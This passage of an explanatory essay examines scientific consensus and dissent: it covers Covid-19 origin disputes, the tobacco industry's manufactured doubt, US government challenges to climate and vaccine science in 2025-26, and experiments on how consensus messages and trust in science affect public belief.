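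### Where the virus came from

Scientists considered three main explanations for the first infections, in Wuhan, China. People might have caught the virus from an animal, perhaps at the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. A researcher might have been infected with a natural virus that scientists had collected. Or the virus might have escaped after scientists altered it in a laboratory. Evidence against deliberate alteration is therefore not necessarily evidence against a laboratory accident, though public statements in early 2020 often conflated the two.

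On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, an infectious disease researcher in California, emailed Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, to say that the virus might have been "engineered". Four days later he called such ideas "crackpot theories". The New Atlantis, an American magazine, contrasts these emails with what scientists told the public. On 6 February the US National Academies wrote to the White House that researchers needed more genetic data to determine the virus's origin. Later that month, 27 scientists cited this letter in The Lancet to support their statement that experts "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus was natural, and they condemned other suggestions as conspiracy theories.

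Peter Daszak, who organised the Lancet letter, had not disclosed that his organisation had supported research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most suspected of a leak. He would have had a reason to publish such a letter whether or not there had been a leak, so his part in it was weak evidence against one.

In March, Andersen and four colleagues wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In 2023 a committee of the US Congress released their private messages, which show that Andersen had called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely" in early February 2020. He told the committee that he had changed his mind because of new evidence, including similar viruses in pangolins. Changing his mind for that reason would be to his credit, even within four days. But in mid-April, a month after the paper came out, he was still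 telling his co-authors that he could not fully rule out a role for laboratory work, a doubt that readers would not have guessed from the paper.

The New Atlantis calls the result a "forced consensus" and argues that a real one usually takes years to form. Time can't be the whole explanation, because scientists correctly agreed within weeks that a new coronavirus was causing the disease. Laboratories in many countries could find the virus in patients and read its genes. They couldn't check its origin in that way, because China had not released detailed records of the first cases and nobody had found an infected animal. Many virologists reasonably thought in early 2020 that a natural origin was the most likely. But the Lancet letter presented this opinion as a settled finding, and its insults gave scientists who disagreed a reason to keep quiet.

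The case for the market has since become stronger. Studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, even those with no known link to it. In 2024 researchers reported genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples from a stall that had also tested positive for the virus. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market, but not that they were infected. Critics also say that Chinese doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there.

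The origin of Covid-19 is still an open question in late 2026. In a survey published in 2024, 168 virologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. An expert group convened by the WHO reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary records. The CIA had favoured a leak since January 2025, though with low confidence. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page that presented a leak as the true origin. The Lancet letter and the White House page contradict each other, but both claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed.

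### Claims that held up

The disputes over airborne spread and the virus's origin are well known because officials and scientists handled them badly. They help explain how such errors happen, for example when experts in one discipline speak for several, or when scientists leave their private doubts out of a paper. But like the famous mistakes of earlier science, they can't show how common such errors are.

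Mainstream scientists were right about several of their most disputed claims. In spring 2020 many politicians and some doctors promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, while most specialists said nobody should rely on it without a proper trial. The British RECOVERY trial then gave it to 1,561 hospital patients chosen at random. Within 28 days 27 per cent had died, compared with 25 per cent of those who received only the usual care. The same trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent. Doctors had disagreed about steroids beforehand, and most changed their practice within weeks.

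Scientists were also right that the vaccines worked. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, which had more than 43,000 participants, 8 vaccinated people developed Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, compared with 162 who received a placebo. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases. Later studies in many countries confirmed that vaccination greatly reduced the risk of dying. But the trial lasted only a few months and was not designed to show whether vaccinated people could pass on the virus. In July 2021 President Biden told an audience that they would not get Covid if they were vaccinated. By then the Delta variant was infecting vaccinated people, although few of them became seriously ill.

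## Telling honest dissent from manufactured doubt

The physicists who told the World Health Organization in 2020 that Covid-19 spreads through the air challenged official advice because they thought it was wrong. Other people have challenged scientists because they stood to profit from delay. Historians call this second kind of dissent manufactured doubt, meaning doubt that someone produces or promotes to delay action rather than to find the truth. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart because both kinds of critic ask for more evidence and complain that the majority won't listen.

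### How the tobacco industry produced doubt

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and larger studies in 1950 made the case much stronger. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice had caused cancer in 44 per cent of them. That month the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and turned to John Hill, who ran a leading public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that funding science would be better than shunning it. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in more than 400 newspapers and promised to put their customers' health first.

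At least one of the companies already had reason to believe the charge. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

Outsiders learned about such papers decades later. In 1994 an anonymous source who used the name "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to a professor in San Francisco, whose team turned them into a book, *The Cigarette Papers* (University of California Press). Lawsuits then forced tobacco companies to release far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of their documents. Robert Proctor's *Golden Holocaust* (2011) and the tobacco chapters of *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, rely heavily on them.

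In a 1969 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, somebody at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and establish a controversy. Three years later Fred Panzer, of the industry's lobby group, described its strategy as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". The companies could keep selling cigarettes without winning the argument, as long as smokers, jurors and legislators thought that scientists hadn't made up their minds.

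One method was to pay for research that drew attention away from smoking. The Committee offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, and much of its money went to studies of other possible causes of cancer. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how company lawyers helped choose the projects. Some industry money paid for excellent science. R. J. Reynolds gave grants to Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Such research helped the company regardless of its quality, because it associated tobacco with respected scientists.

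The companies also demanded certainty, saying that statistics could never prove that smoking causes cancer and calling for more research. By the threshold formula from the pandemic example, anyone who wants to be 99 per cent sure before warning smokers is treating a needless warning as 99 times worse than a missed hazard.

A third method was to promote the few scientists who disagreed. Ronald Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, suggested in the 1950s that a gene might make people both want to smoke and likely to get lung cancer. British tobacco manufacturers paid him as a consultant, but his suggestion was reasonable at first, and he seems to have believed it. The American industry sent doctors a free newsletter that reported studies favourable to smoking. The industry could mislead doctors this way without faking anything. If 50 honest studies each have an 80 per cent chance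 of detecting a real harm, about ten will miss it by chance, and a reader who sees only those ten will think the product is safe.

Proctor notes that in 1960 only about a third of American doctors thought the case against cigarettes had been established. Nobody can say how many of the others would have been convinced without the industry's campaign. Doctors also smoked heavily, which gave them their own reason to doubt.

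The sugar industry did this before the tobacco companies. It set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the Tobacco Industry Research Committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director. The tobacco companies kept going after the scientific argument was over. When Philip Morris wanted a hearing before a US Institute of Medicine committee on less harmful tobacco products, it argued that the committee should involve all "stakeholders". According to *Tobacco Company Efforts*, this helped to present the industry and the "health establishment" as two legitimate sides in need of a mediator. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), Proctor says the companies were by then telling juries that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous but nobody had proof. By that argument,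 smokers who fell ill had only themselves to blame.

Oreskes and Conway found that a few physicists disputed one danger after another. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, oversaw the R. J. Reynolds grants and later attacked the consensus on global warming. Fred Singer disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and climate change. Oreskes and Conway think fear of government regulation motivated these men more than money did. Outsiders should be suspicious of someone who finds the evidence inadequate whenever it would justify regulation, but that history can't show which of the person's arguments are wrong.

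### Can dissent harm science?

John Stuart Mill thought even mistaken critics help, because they force other people to remember why they believe what they do. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent makes it harder for scientists to learn, because researchers must keep answering the same objections, and some become afraid to study a subject or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. In 2010, for example, Virginia's attorney general demanded years of emails and other records concerning the climate scientist Michael Mann. The state's highest court rejected the demand two years later, but a young researcher who watched the case might well have chosen another subject.

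Biddle and Leuschner say that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if it meets four conditions:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- The dissenters go to great lengths to avoid a needless cost to producers, and accept more danger to the public in return.
- The costs to producers and the dangers to the public fall mostly on different people.

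The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. Wrongly rejecting the link with cancer killed people, the industry selected evidence to suit itself, and smokers bore the risk while shareholders kept the profits. The conditions don't apply to many useful critics. A doctor who warns that a profitable drug causes heart attacks is protecting the public at the producer's expense, so she can't meet the third condition even if her research is poor. But they also don't apply to most opposition to vaccines, because people who blame vaccines for autism aren't trying to protect manufacturers from needless costs. Biddle and Leuschner never said that their conditions would cover all harmful dissent, but they leave out one of the most harmful examples.

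The best argument for their approach is that raising doubts takes less work than answering them. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that people who attack science often act within the law and pick on the weakest points of science as a social activity. If scientists have to treat every objection as sincere, a company can keep them busy for as long as it can afford to keep raising objections.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found criteria that reliably pick out harmful dissent. Outsiders can't see a dissenter's motives, and someone with bad motives may still have found a real error. Experts disagree about which standards are established and whether a particular study violates them, and sometimes the dissenter is challenging the standard itself. For example, the physicists who said Covid-19 was airborne rejected a rule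 about droplets that many medical guidelines treated as established. People also disagree about which consequences are severe, which is partly a question of values.

A rule for identifying manufactured dissent can be right most of the time and still block many honest papers. Suppose 20 of every 100 dissenting papers are manufactured, and the rule blocks 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will block 18 manufactured papers and 8 honest ones, so nearly a third of the blocked papers will be honest. If only 5 in 100 are manufactured, about two-thirds of the blocked papers will be honest. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that some critics never write their papers because they have seen what happens to people accused of manufacturing doubt.

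Their last objection is that attacking dissenters doesn't address people's reasons for distrusting scientists. Some scientists have concealed payments from industry or exaggerated their results, and some policies that officials describe as scientific depend on values the public doesn't share. Silencing dissenters changes none of this and may give people another reason for distrust. *What's wrong with misinformation?* makes the related complaint that researchers who study "misinformation" treat controversies as conflicts between true and false beliefs, so they lose sight of the ethical and political disagreements involved and end up supporting the orthodox view.

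De Melo-Martín and Intemann have the stronger argument against rules for excluding people. A journal or government that could suppress "harmful" dissent would often suppress legitimate dissent by mistake, and would sometimes be tempted to do it deliberately. But nobody has time to consider every objection, so journalists, teachers and readers must decide which ones deserve attention. Ignoring a critic is much less drastic than silencing him, and a reader who ignores one by mistake can reconsider later.

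### When the government is the dissenter

Most writing on manufactured doubt is about companies trying to stop a government from acting on a scientific consensus. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, government bodies themselves challenged scientific consensus.

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a critical review of the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had chosen its five authors, who had all publicly criticised mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they weren't rejecting the claim on which climate scientists have been surveyed. They argued that many climate models predict too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming may do less economic harm than people commonly believe. Wright wrote in the foreword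 that he had wanted to encourage debate, and that it might surprise readers how far the conclusions differed from the "mainstream narrative".

On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed the evidence at their own expense. That September, they reported that the finding was accurate, that later evidence had strengthened it, and that the harm to Americans was "beyond scientific dispute". A separate review of over 400 pages by more than 85 climate scientists answered the Energy Department's report point by point, which the academies' report did not do.

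One of their complaints shows how an accurate figure can mislead. The department's report used a graph from a 2019 paper by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues to show that early models had overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. But that paper's main finding was that 14 of 17 old projections got the relationship between emissions and warming about right.

The department disbanded the group in September 2025, the day after public comments closed and before the group had published any answer to its critics. Its members said they would continue on their own. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a balanced membership. The EPA repealed its finding in February anyway. It said it wasn't relying on the report, and based the repeal mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act. States and environmental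 groups challenged the repeal in court.

Kennedy, the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the CDC's November 2025 rewrite of its page on vaccines and autism. The sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" remained as a heading, with an asterisk, because he had promised a senator he would keep it. He accepted that large studies had found no link with the MMR vaccine, but said nobody had properly studied the shots babies receive in their first year.

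The strongest part of Kennedy's case rested on a 2011 conclusion by the US Institute of Medicine that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But in July 2025 a Danish team that included Anders Hviid reported that, among 1.2 million children, it had found no more autism in those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and it refused.

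Science-Based Medicine (2025), a blog by doctors and scientists who criticise quackery, ran a post headed "The CDC is lying to you about vaccines and autism". The American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 good studies in seven countries had found no link. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 recent studies and reached the same conclusion, judging that the few suggesting a link had serious flaws. The CDC kept its disputed wording when it revised the page in July 2026. In October Kennedy's department opened a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The cancer surgeon David Gorski, who co-founded Science-Based Medicine, called the clinic a likely sham because officials had announced no budget, structure or leadership, and he expects it to produce "evidence" for eliminating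 vaccines.

Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" directs agencies to rely on research that is, among other things, reproducible, open about its uncertainties, and free of conflicts of interest. Hardly any scientist would object to these principles. The dispute is over who enforces them, because the order lets agency heads have political appointees handle alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter calling the result "fool's gold" and saying that officials could use the rules to discard findings they disliked. The order's supporters can reply that scientists had long known about replication problems and been slow to fix them.

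The Natural Historian's *Gold-Standard Science Requires More Than Crisis Rhetoric* (2026) responds to an essay by Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, and concedes several of his points. It agrees, for example, that peer review doesn't certify that a paper is true, because reviewers seldom rerun an experiment or check every number.

People can also manufacture doubt by demanding strict standards. In the 1990s Philip Morris secretly funded a coalition for "sound science" and promoted rules for epidemiology under which regulators would have discounted any risk smaller than a doubling. Second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by only about a quarter, so regulators would have discounted that risk however many studies agreed. A standard is suspicious if people choose it to exclude one result, or apply it to only one side. The day before Trump signed his order, which remains in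 force, Kennedy's commission on children's health published a report that cited several studies that don't exist, and the White House blamed formatting errors.

### The argument that consensus shut out dissent

The officials behind these changes say they are letting in people whom scientific institutions had kept out. Of these officials, Bhattacharya has the best claim to have been kept out himself. In October 2020, while at Stanford, he co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting old people from Covid-19 while everyone else returned to normal life. Four days later Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, called the three authors "fringe epidemiologists" in an email to Anthony Fauci and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". Bhattacharya told the Senate in 2025 that dissent is "the very essence of science".

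A published rebuttal is a normal response to a bad argument, and many epidemiologists thought the proposal was unworkable because old people live among younger ones. But Collins controlled most of the money medical researchers depend on. A young scientist who half agreed with the declaration would have had a good reason to keep quiet, and outsiders would then have overestimated how united the experts were.

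However, that complaint is harder to make on behalf of a government. Wright chose every author of his report, and Kennedy could rewrite the CDC's page without persuading its scientists. Past exclusion is a reason to give a critic a hearing, but it doesn't make his claims more likely to be true. Readers would have learned far more if Wright had appointed a balanced panel of five critics and five mainstream climate scientists, and published what they could and couldn't agree on.

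### Ioannidis and Gorski

John Ioannidis, the epidemiologist who argued that most published findings are false, thinks some defenders of science harm it. He asks in the title of an article on science journalism, published online in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine* in October 2026, whether journalists and advocates are "disseminating, facilitating, defending, shaping, terrorizing, or usurping science". Gorski (2026), in *What is the greatest threat to science in the US?*, describes the article's target as journalists who wrongly present views as "science-based".

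In an article on "misinformation" labels from earlier in 2026, Ioannidis had already criticized scientists who do this. In a paragraph that Science-Based Medicine reprints, he complains that some scientists "self-anoint themselves as 'science-based' communicators" and obsessively blame colleagues they disagree with. He argues that treating serious researchers as quacks leaves the public unable to tell the two apart, which benefits real quacks, and that accusers embarrass science when they turn out to be wrong.

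In March 2020, John Ioannidis wrote that governments were acting on very poor data, and gave an example in which Covid-19 would kill about 10,000 Americans. More than a million eventually died. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* reports that a chemist called the essay "content-free, logic-free drivel", and argues that scientists overreacted. BMJ's *An open plea for dignity and respect in science* (2021) accepts that some criticisms of a study he co-wrote were valid, but says that many attackers distorted his position or accused him, without evidence, of political or financial motives.

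Gorski, writing as Orac (2026), replies in *John Ioannidis has zero clue what the greatest threat to science is* that Ioannidis has missed a far greater threat. He accuses the Trump administration of trying to impose its ideology on all federally funded research, and calls this "Lysenkoism 2.0" after Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity became official Soviet doctrine because Stalin liked them. The comparison goes too far, since Lysenko's opponents went to prison and some died there. But Gorski is right that a government is a greater threat than a journalist, because it can end the research and not just damage a scientist's reputation. One study counted 383 clinical trials, with more than 74,000 participants, that lost NIH grants between February and August 2025.

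Still, Ioannidis could be right about journalists even if the government is worse. Jonathan Howard, a neurologist who writes for the blog, answers that charge more directly. He points out that the paragraph contains no example of a false accusation, and says that he has always quoted Ioannidis at length and that he emailed him before publishing his first criticism. That is a fair reply, because nobody can check an accusation against unnamed people. But Howard also writes that doctors who spread Covid misinformation or promoted Kennedy have "permanently forfeited the right to be taken seriously", which is very close to what Ioannidis complains about. Such a doctor might be right about the next question, and a reader who followed Howard's rule would never find out.

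### Tests for a dissenter

It is usually better to examine what dissenters claim and how they respond to evidence than to guess at their motives. R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer is a good example, because an honest and brilliant man proposed it and the tobacco industry then exploited it.

Fisher made a specific claim, that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. "Studies have not ruled out a link" is much vaguer, because it leaves open which vaccine would cause how much autism in which children. The Energy Department's authors did better, since anyone can compare their claims about models and extreme weather with measurements.

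A specific claim is one that evidence can refute. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what Fisher's idea would require. If smoking were harmless and the gene did all the damage, then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk ≤ share of smokers with the gene ÷ share of non-smokers with the gene.

Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so for a gene to explain the difference instead of smoking, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5 per cent of non-smokers had it, at least 45 per cent of smokers would need to have it. If 12 per cent of non-smokers had it, more than 100 per cent of smokers would need it, which is impossible. Nobody had found a gene anything like that. A reader can ask a dissenter what result would change his mind, and has reason to be wary if he has no answer.

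Honest critics also drop objections that others have answered. The tobacco industry was still paying for research into inherited causes of lung cancer many years after Cornfield's paper. When autism rates kept rising after manufacturers removed thimerosal from most childhood vaccines, many people who had blamed that preservative began to blame aluminium. Testing a new explanation is reasonable, but someone who never admits that the old one was wrong probably won't accept the next negative result either.

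Money behind a claim is a reason to examine it more closely, but doesn't refute it, as Prusiner's work on prions shows. Undisclosed funding is more worrying than declared funding. Philip Morris International paid for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose newsletter shared industry-funded research without disclosing the funder, according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*. Good works can also be part of a campaign, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that the real purpose of the tobacco industry's programmes to prevent youth smoking was to fight regulation. Officials may gain votes or power from a claim instead of money, so it helps to ask who benefits from delay as well as who pays. People who allege such motives also need evidence, which many of Ioannidis's attackers didn't have.

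The hardest test is whether the dissenter can explain the evidence that persuaded everyone else. Barry Marshall could explain why acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers and why the ulcers came back. Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. That could explain why smokers had more lung cancer, but it couldn't easily explain the steep rise in lung cancer within a few decades, since a population's genes change far more slowly. It also didn't explain why people who gave up smoking became less likely to get the disease than people who carried on, unless the gene also determined who quit.

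## How the public responds to appeals to science

Few people examine a dissenting scientist as closely as Jerome Cornfield examined Ronald Fisher. They are more likely to hear that nearly all scientists agree, and psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how hearing this affects people's opinions. These experiments usually test a statement of fact, such as "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening", rather than a command to believe the science.

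### Does stating the consensus change minds?

Many people don't know how much scientists agree. In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) report that, of 1,146 American adults surveyed in November 2025, 57 per cent knew most scientists think global warming is happening, while 23 per cent thought scientists disagreed a lot about it. Researchers have found that correcting this mistake has very different effects on what people think scientists believe, what people believe themselves, and what they want society to do.

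The best-known theory is that when people learn how widely scientists agree about climate change, their own views on it change too. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, randomly divided 1,104 Americans into 11 groups. Ten saw some version of the message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and a control group read unrelated news. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with the control group. The researchers called this estimate a "gateway belief" and concluded that raising it made people more certain that humans were changing the climate and more worried about it, which in turn increased their support for action.

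Dan Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed their data and found little sign of the later steps. On scales from 0 to 100, people who had seen the message scored only 1.3 points higher than the control group on belief that the climate is changing, and 2.5 points higher on support for action. Neither difference was statistically significant. The original paper had reported that belief and support rose during the experiment, but its averages included the control group, whose answers rose too.

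Kahan also objected that the researchers had randomised only who saw the message. They had found that people who raised their estimates of the consensus also tended to become more concerned about the climate, but this was a correlation. Participants who guessed what the researchers hoped to hear and raised all their answers would have contributed to it.

Kahan's result leaves open whether the message affected support. The control group had only about 100 people, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. But the gateway model itself implies a very small effect. In the model, a 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus increases belief in human causation by 1.9 points (12.8 × 0.15), which increases support for action by about 0.15 points (1.9 × 0.08). The routes through worry and through belief in climate change bring the total to about half a point out of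 100.

Van der Linden's team defended the model in a reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, which cited a much larger experiment. In that experiment, described in *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019), half of 6,301 Americans saw the message and the other half did a word puzzle. This time belief, worry and support all rose significantly more among those who saw the message.

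Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 means that the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 54 per cent of those who didn't; with no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The effects in the 2019 experiment look larger than they should because the researchers compared them with the variation in how much people *changed* their answers, which is smaller than the variation in the answers themselves. The middle column below uses the variation in the answers, and the last column comes from a later experiment in 27 countries.

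| Effect of the message on | US study, as reported | US study, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested 10,527 people for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. One group read about the 97 per cent consensus among climate scientists, another also read that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read that 97 per cent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. Participants already put the climate consensus at about 85 per cent on average, which left less room for improvement than in the American study. Adding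 the 88 per cent figure didn't make people more worried or more willing to support action than the 97 per cent figure alone.

The researchers recruited mostly through social media and personal networks, and 68 per cent of the participants had a university degree. The Lebanese sample had only nine people. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the effects are small in many places than it does about how they differ between countries.

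*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) reached similar results by combining 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message about scientific consensus raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The effects were similar for climate change and modified food, but there were too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion.

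Researchers still disagree about whether consensus messages have a very small effect on support for policy or none at all. In the 2019 experiment, the message raised support by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combines nine studies with 12,975 participants and reports that consensus messages do increase support for climate action, but it estimates the effect through the same chain of beliefs, so Kahan's objection to the later links applies here too.

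A person can accept the message and still think society is already doing enough, so a small effect on policy doesn't necessarily reflect a failure of reasoning.

### Backfire, forgetting and rival messages

Some psychologists feared that conservatives would resent consensus messages and move further from the scientists' view. Kahan cites two studies that found this backlash in some Americans, one among strong believers in free markets and the other among politically sophisticated Republicans. But the backlash seems uncommon. Rode (2022) accepts that consensus messages may irritate some conservatives, but found no sign across many experiments that this turns them against the scientists' conclusion. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, probably because they started with lower ones.

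The effects of consensus messages may fade over time or when people hear opposing claims. Kahan describes an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message made Americans think human-caused climate change more likely, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message alone raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by about 20 points. When people then read a message disputing the consensus, the gain fell to half a point. Warning them in advance that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a more detailed warning preserved about two-thirds.

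### Consensus messages about vaccines

Telling people about a scientific consensus may not persuade them, even when their views correlate strongly with how much they think scientists agree. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, surveyed Poles in December 2021 and found that those who thought more medical scientists considered Covid-19 vaccines safe were much more likely to think the vaccines worked (a correlation of 0.69). In two experiments, telling people about the consensus raised their estimates of agreement, and in one the increase lasted at least a week. But it had no significant effect on their attitudes to the vaccines or their intention to have one. The correlation may be due to people who already liked the vaccines assuming that scientists did too.

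An early American experiment had been more encouraging. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who learned of the consensus were less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, by about half a standard deviation. But the control group had only 43 people. *When experts matter* reports experiments with 5,087 people in Spain. No version of the message affected their beliefs about vaccines, though scientific consensus did persuade some of them that genetically modified organisms are safe.

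The most important exception is a Czech experiment that measured vaccinations as well as opinions. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, polled almost 10,000 doctors and found that about 90 per cent trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50 per cent. When the researchers gave the true figure to a randomly chosen group, its vaccination rate rose about four percentage points above that of people who weren't told, and most of that gap remained nine months later.

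The Czechs had underestimated the consensus more than the Poles, whose average guess was 68 per cent. They also learned the true figure in early 2021, before most of them could get a vaccine, while the Poles had already had months to decide. The Czech message was also about doctors, whom people know personally. Any of these differences could explain why the message worked in the Czech Republic but not in Poland. The Czech result also suggests that a message matters most just before a decision, because people who get vaccinated remain vaccinated even if they later forget why they did it.

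Most of these messages state a percentage without explaining why it should count as evidence. *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) tested a fuller approach in three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. The researchers taught people why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it, then gave them a news article reporting a consensus. For genetically modified food, this corrected more false beliefs than the article alone, but it may not work for climate change. The approach treats people as able to judge second-order evidence, and it could help them with other scientific questions.

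### When trust in science misleads

People who trust science can still be fooled by false claims that look scientific. In *Misplaced Trust* (2021), the psychologists Thomas O'Brien, Ryan Palmer and Dolores Albarracín reported four online experiments, each with between 382 and 605 Americans. Participants read a false story claiming either that a fictional virus was created as a bioweapon or that genetically modified food causes tumours. One version of each story quoted scientists and cited research, and the other quoted activists. People with more trust in science were more likely to believe and share the version with scientific references than the version without them.

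Of these experiments, the fourth comes closest to testing the slogan "trust the science". The researchers first asked some participants to think of ways science had benefited humanity, and others to think of times when people needed to think for themselves and not blindly trust the media or other sources. The reminder to think critically reduced belief in the false story, but the reminder to trust science did not.

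However, the experiments don't show that people who trust science are generally more gullible. Nobody could have known from experience that the virus did not exist, and a reader with only a short article to go on can reasonably give more weight to a claim from a university scientist than to the same claim from an activist. The participants mistook an imitation for the real thing, and *Who Speaks for Science?* likewise describes belief in bad science as a failure to tell real expertise from imitations rather than a failure of trust.

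The reminder to think critically may also make people doubt true stories. All the stories tested were false, so anything that made people more suspicious would have improved their answers. To find out whether the reminder improved people's judgment, researchers would have to include true stories as well.

People can also find a scientist credible without understanding anything he says. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues reported this "Einstein effect" in a 2022 study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each participant read two profound-sounding but meaningless passages, one attributed to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. About 76 per cent rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. The scientist had the advantage in every country, though a smaller one among religious people.

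A rating in the middle of the scale may only mean "I can't tell". Most people can't understand real physics either, so a reader who can't make sense of a physicist's sentence may reasonably blame herself. But if an audience can't distinguish physics from nonsense, a fraud needs only the title and the vocabulary to pass as a physicist.

People can trust science and still believe conspiracy theories. *I trust my immunity more than your vaccines* reports surveys in which more than 70 per cent of people trusted science to deal with the pandemic and 40 per cent endorsed conspiracy theories about Covid-19. These add up to more than 110 per cent, so at least one person in ten must have done both. Even so, distrust is usually the bigger danger. According to *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge*, low trust in scientists contributed more to such beliefs than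 a lack of scientific knowledge or a critical attitude towards science.

### Does doing one's own research help?

People who are told not to trust a source blindly often search the internet. This is sensible, but it can make them more likely to believe false news. In five experiments published in Nature, Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to judge recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. In the first, the researchers encouraged a random group to look for evidence online before deciding. That group was about 19 per cent more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true.

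In the second experiment, people judged each article before and after searching. Of those who at first correctly identified an article as false or misleading, about 18 per cent later called it true. The effect also appeared with articles that were months old.

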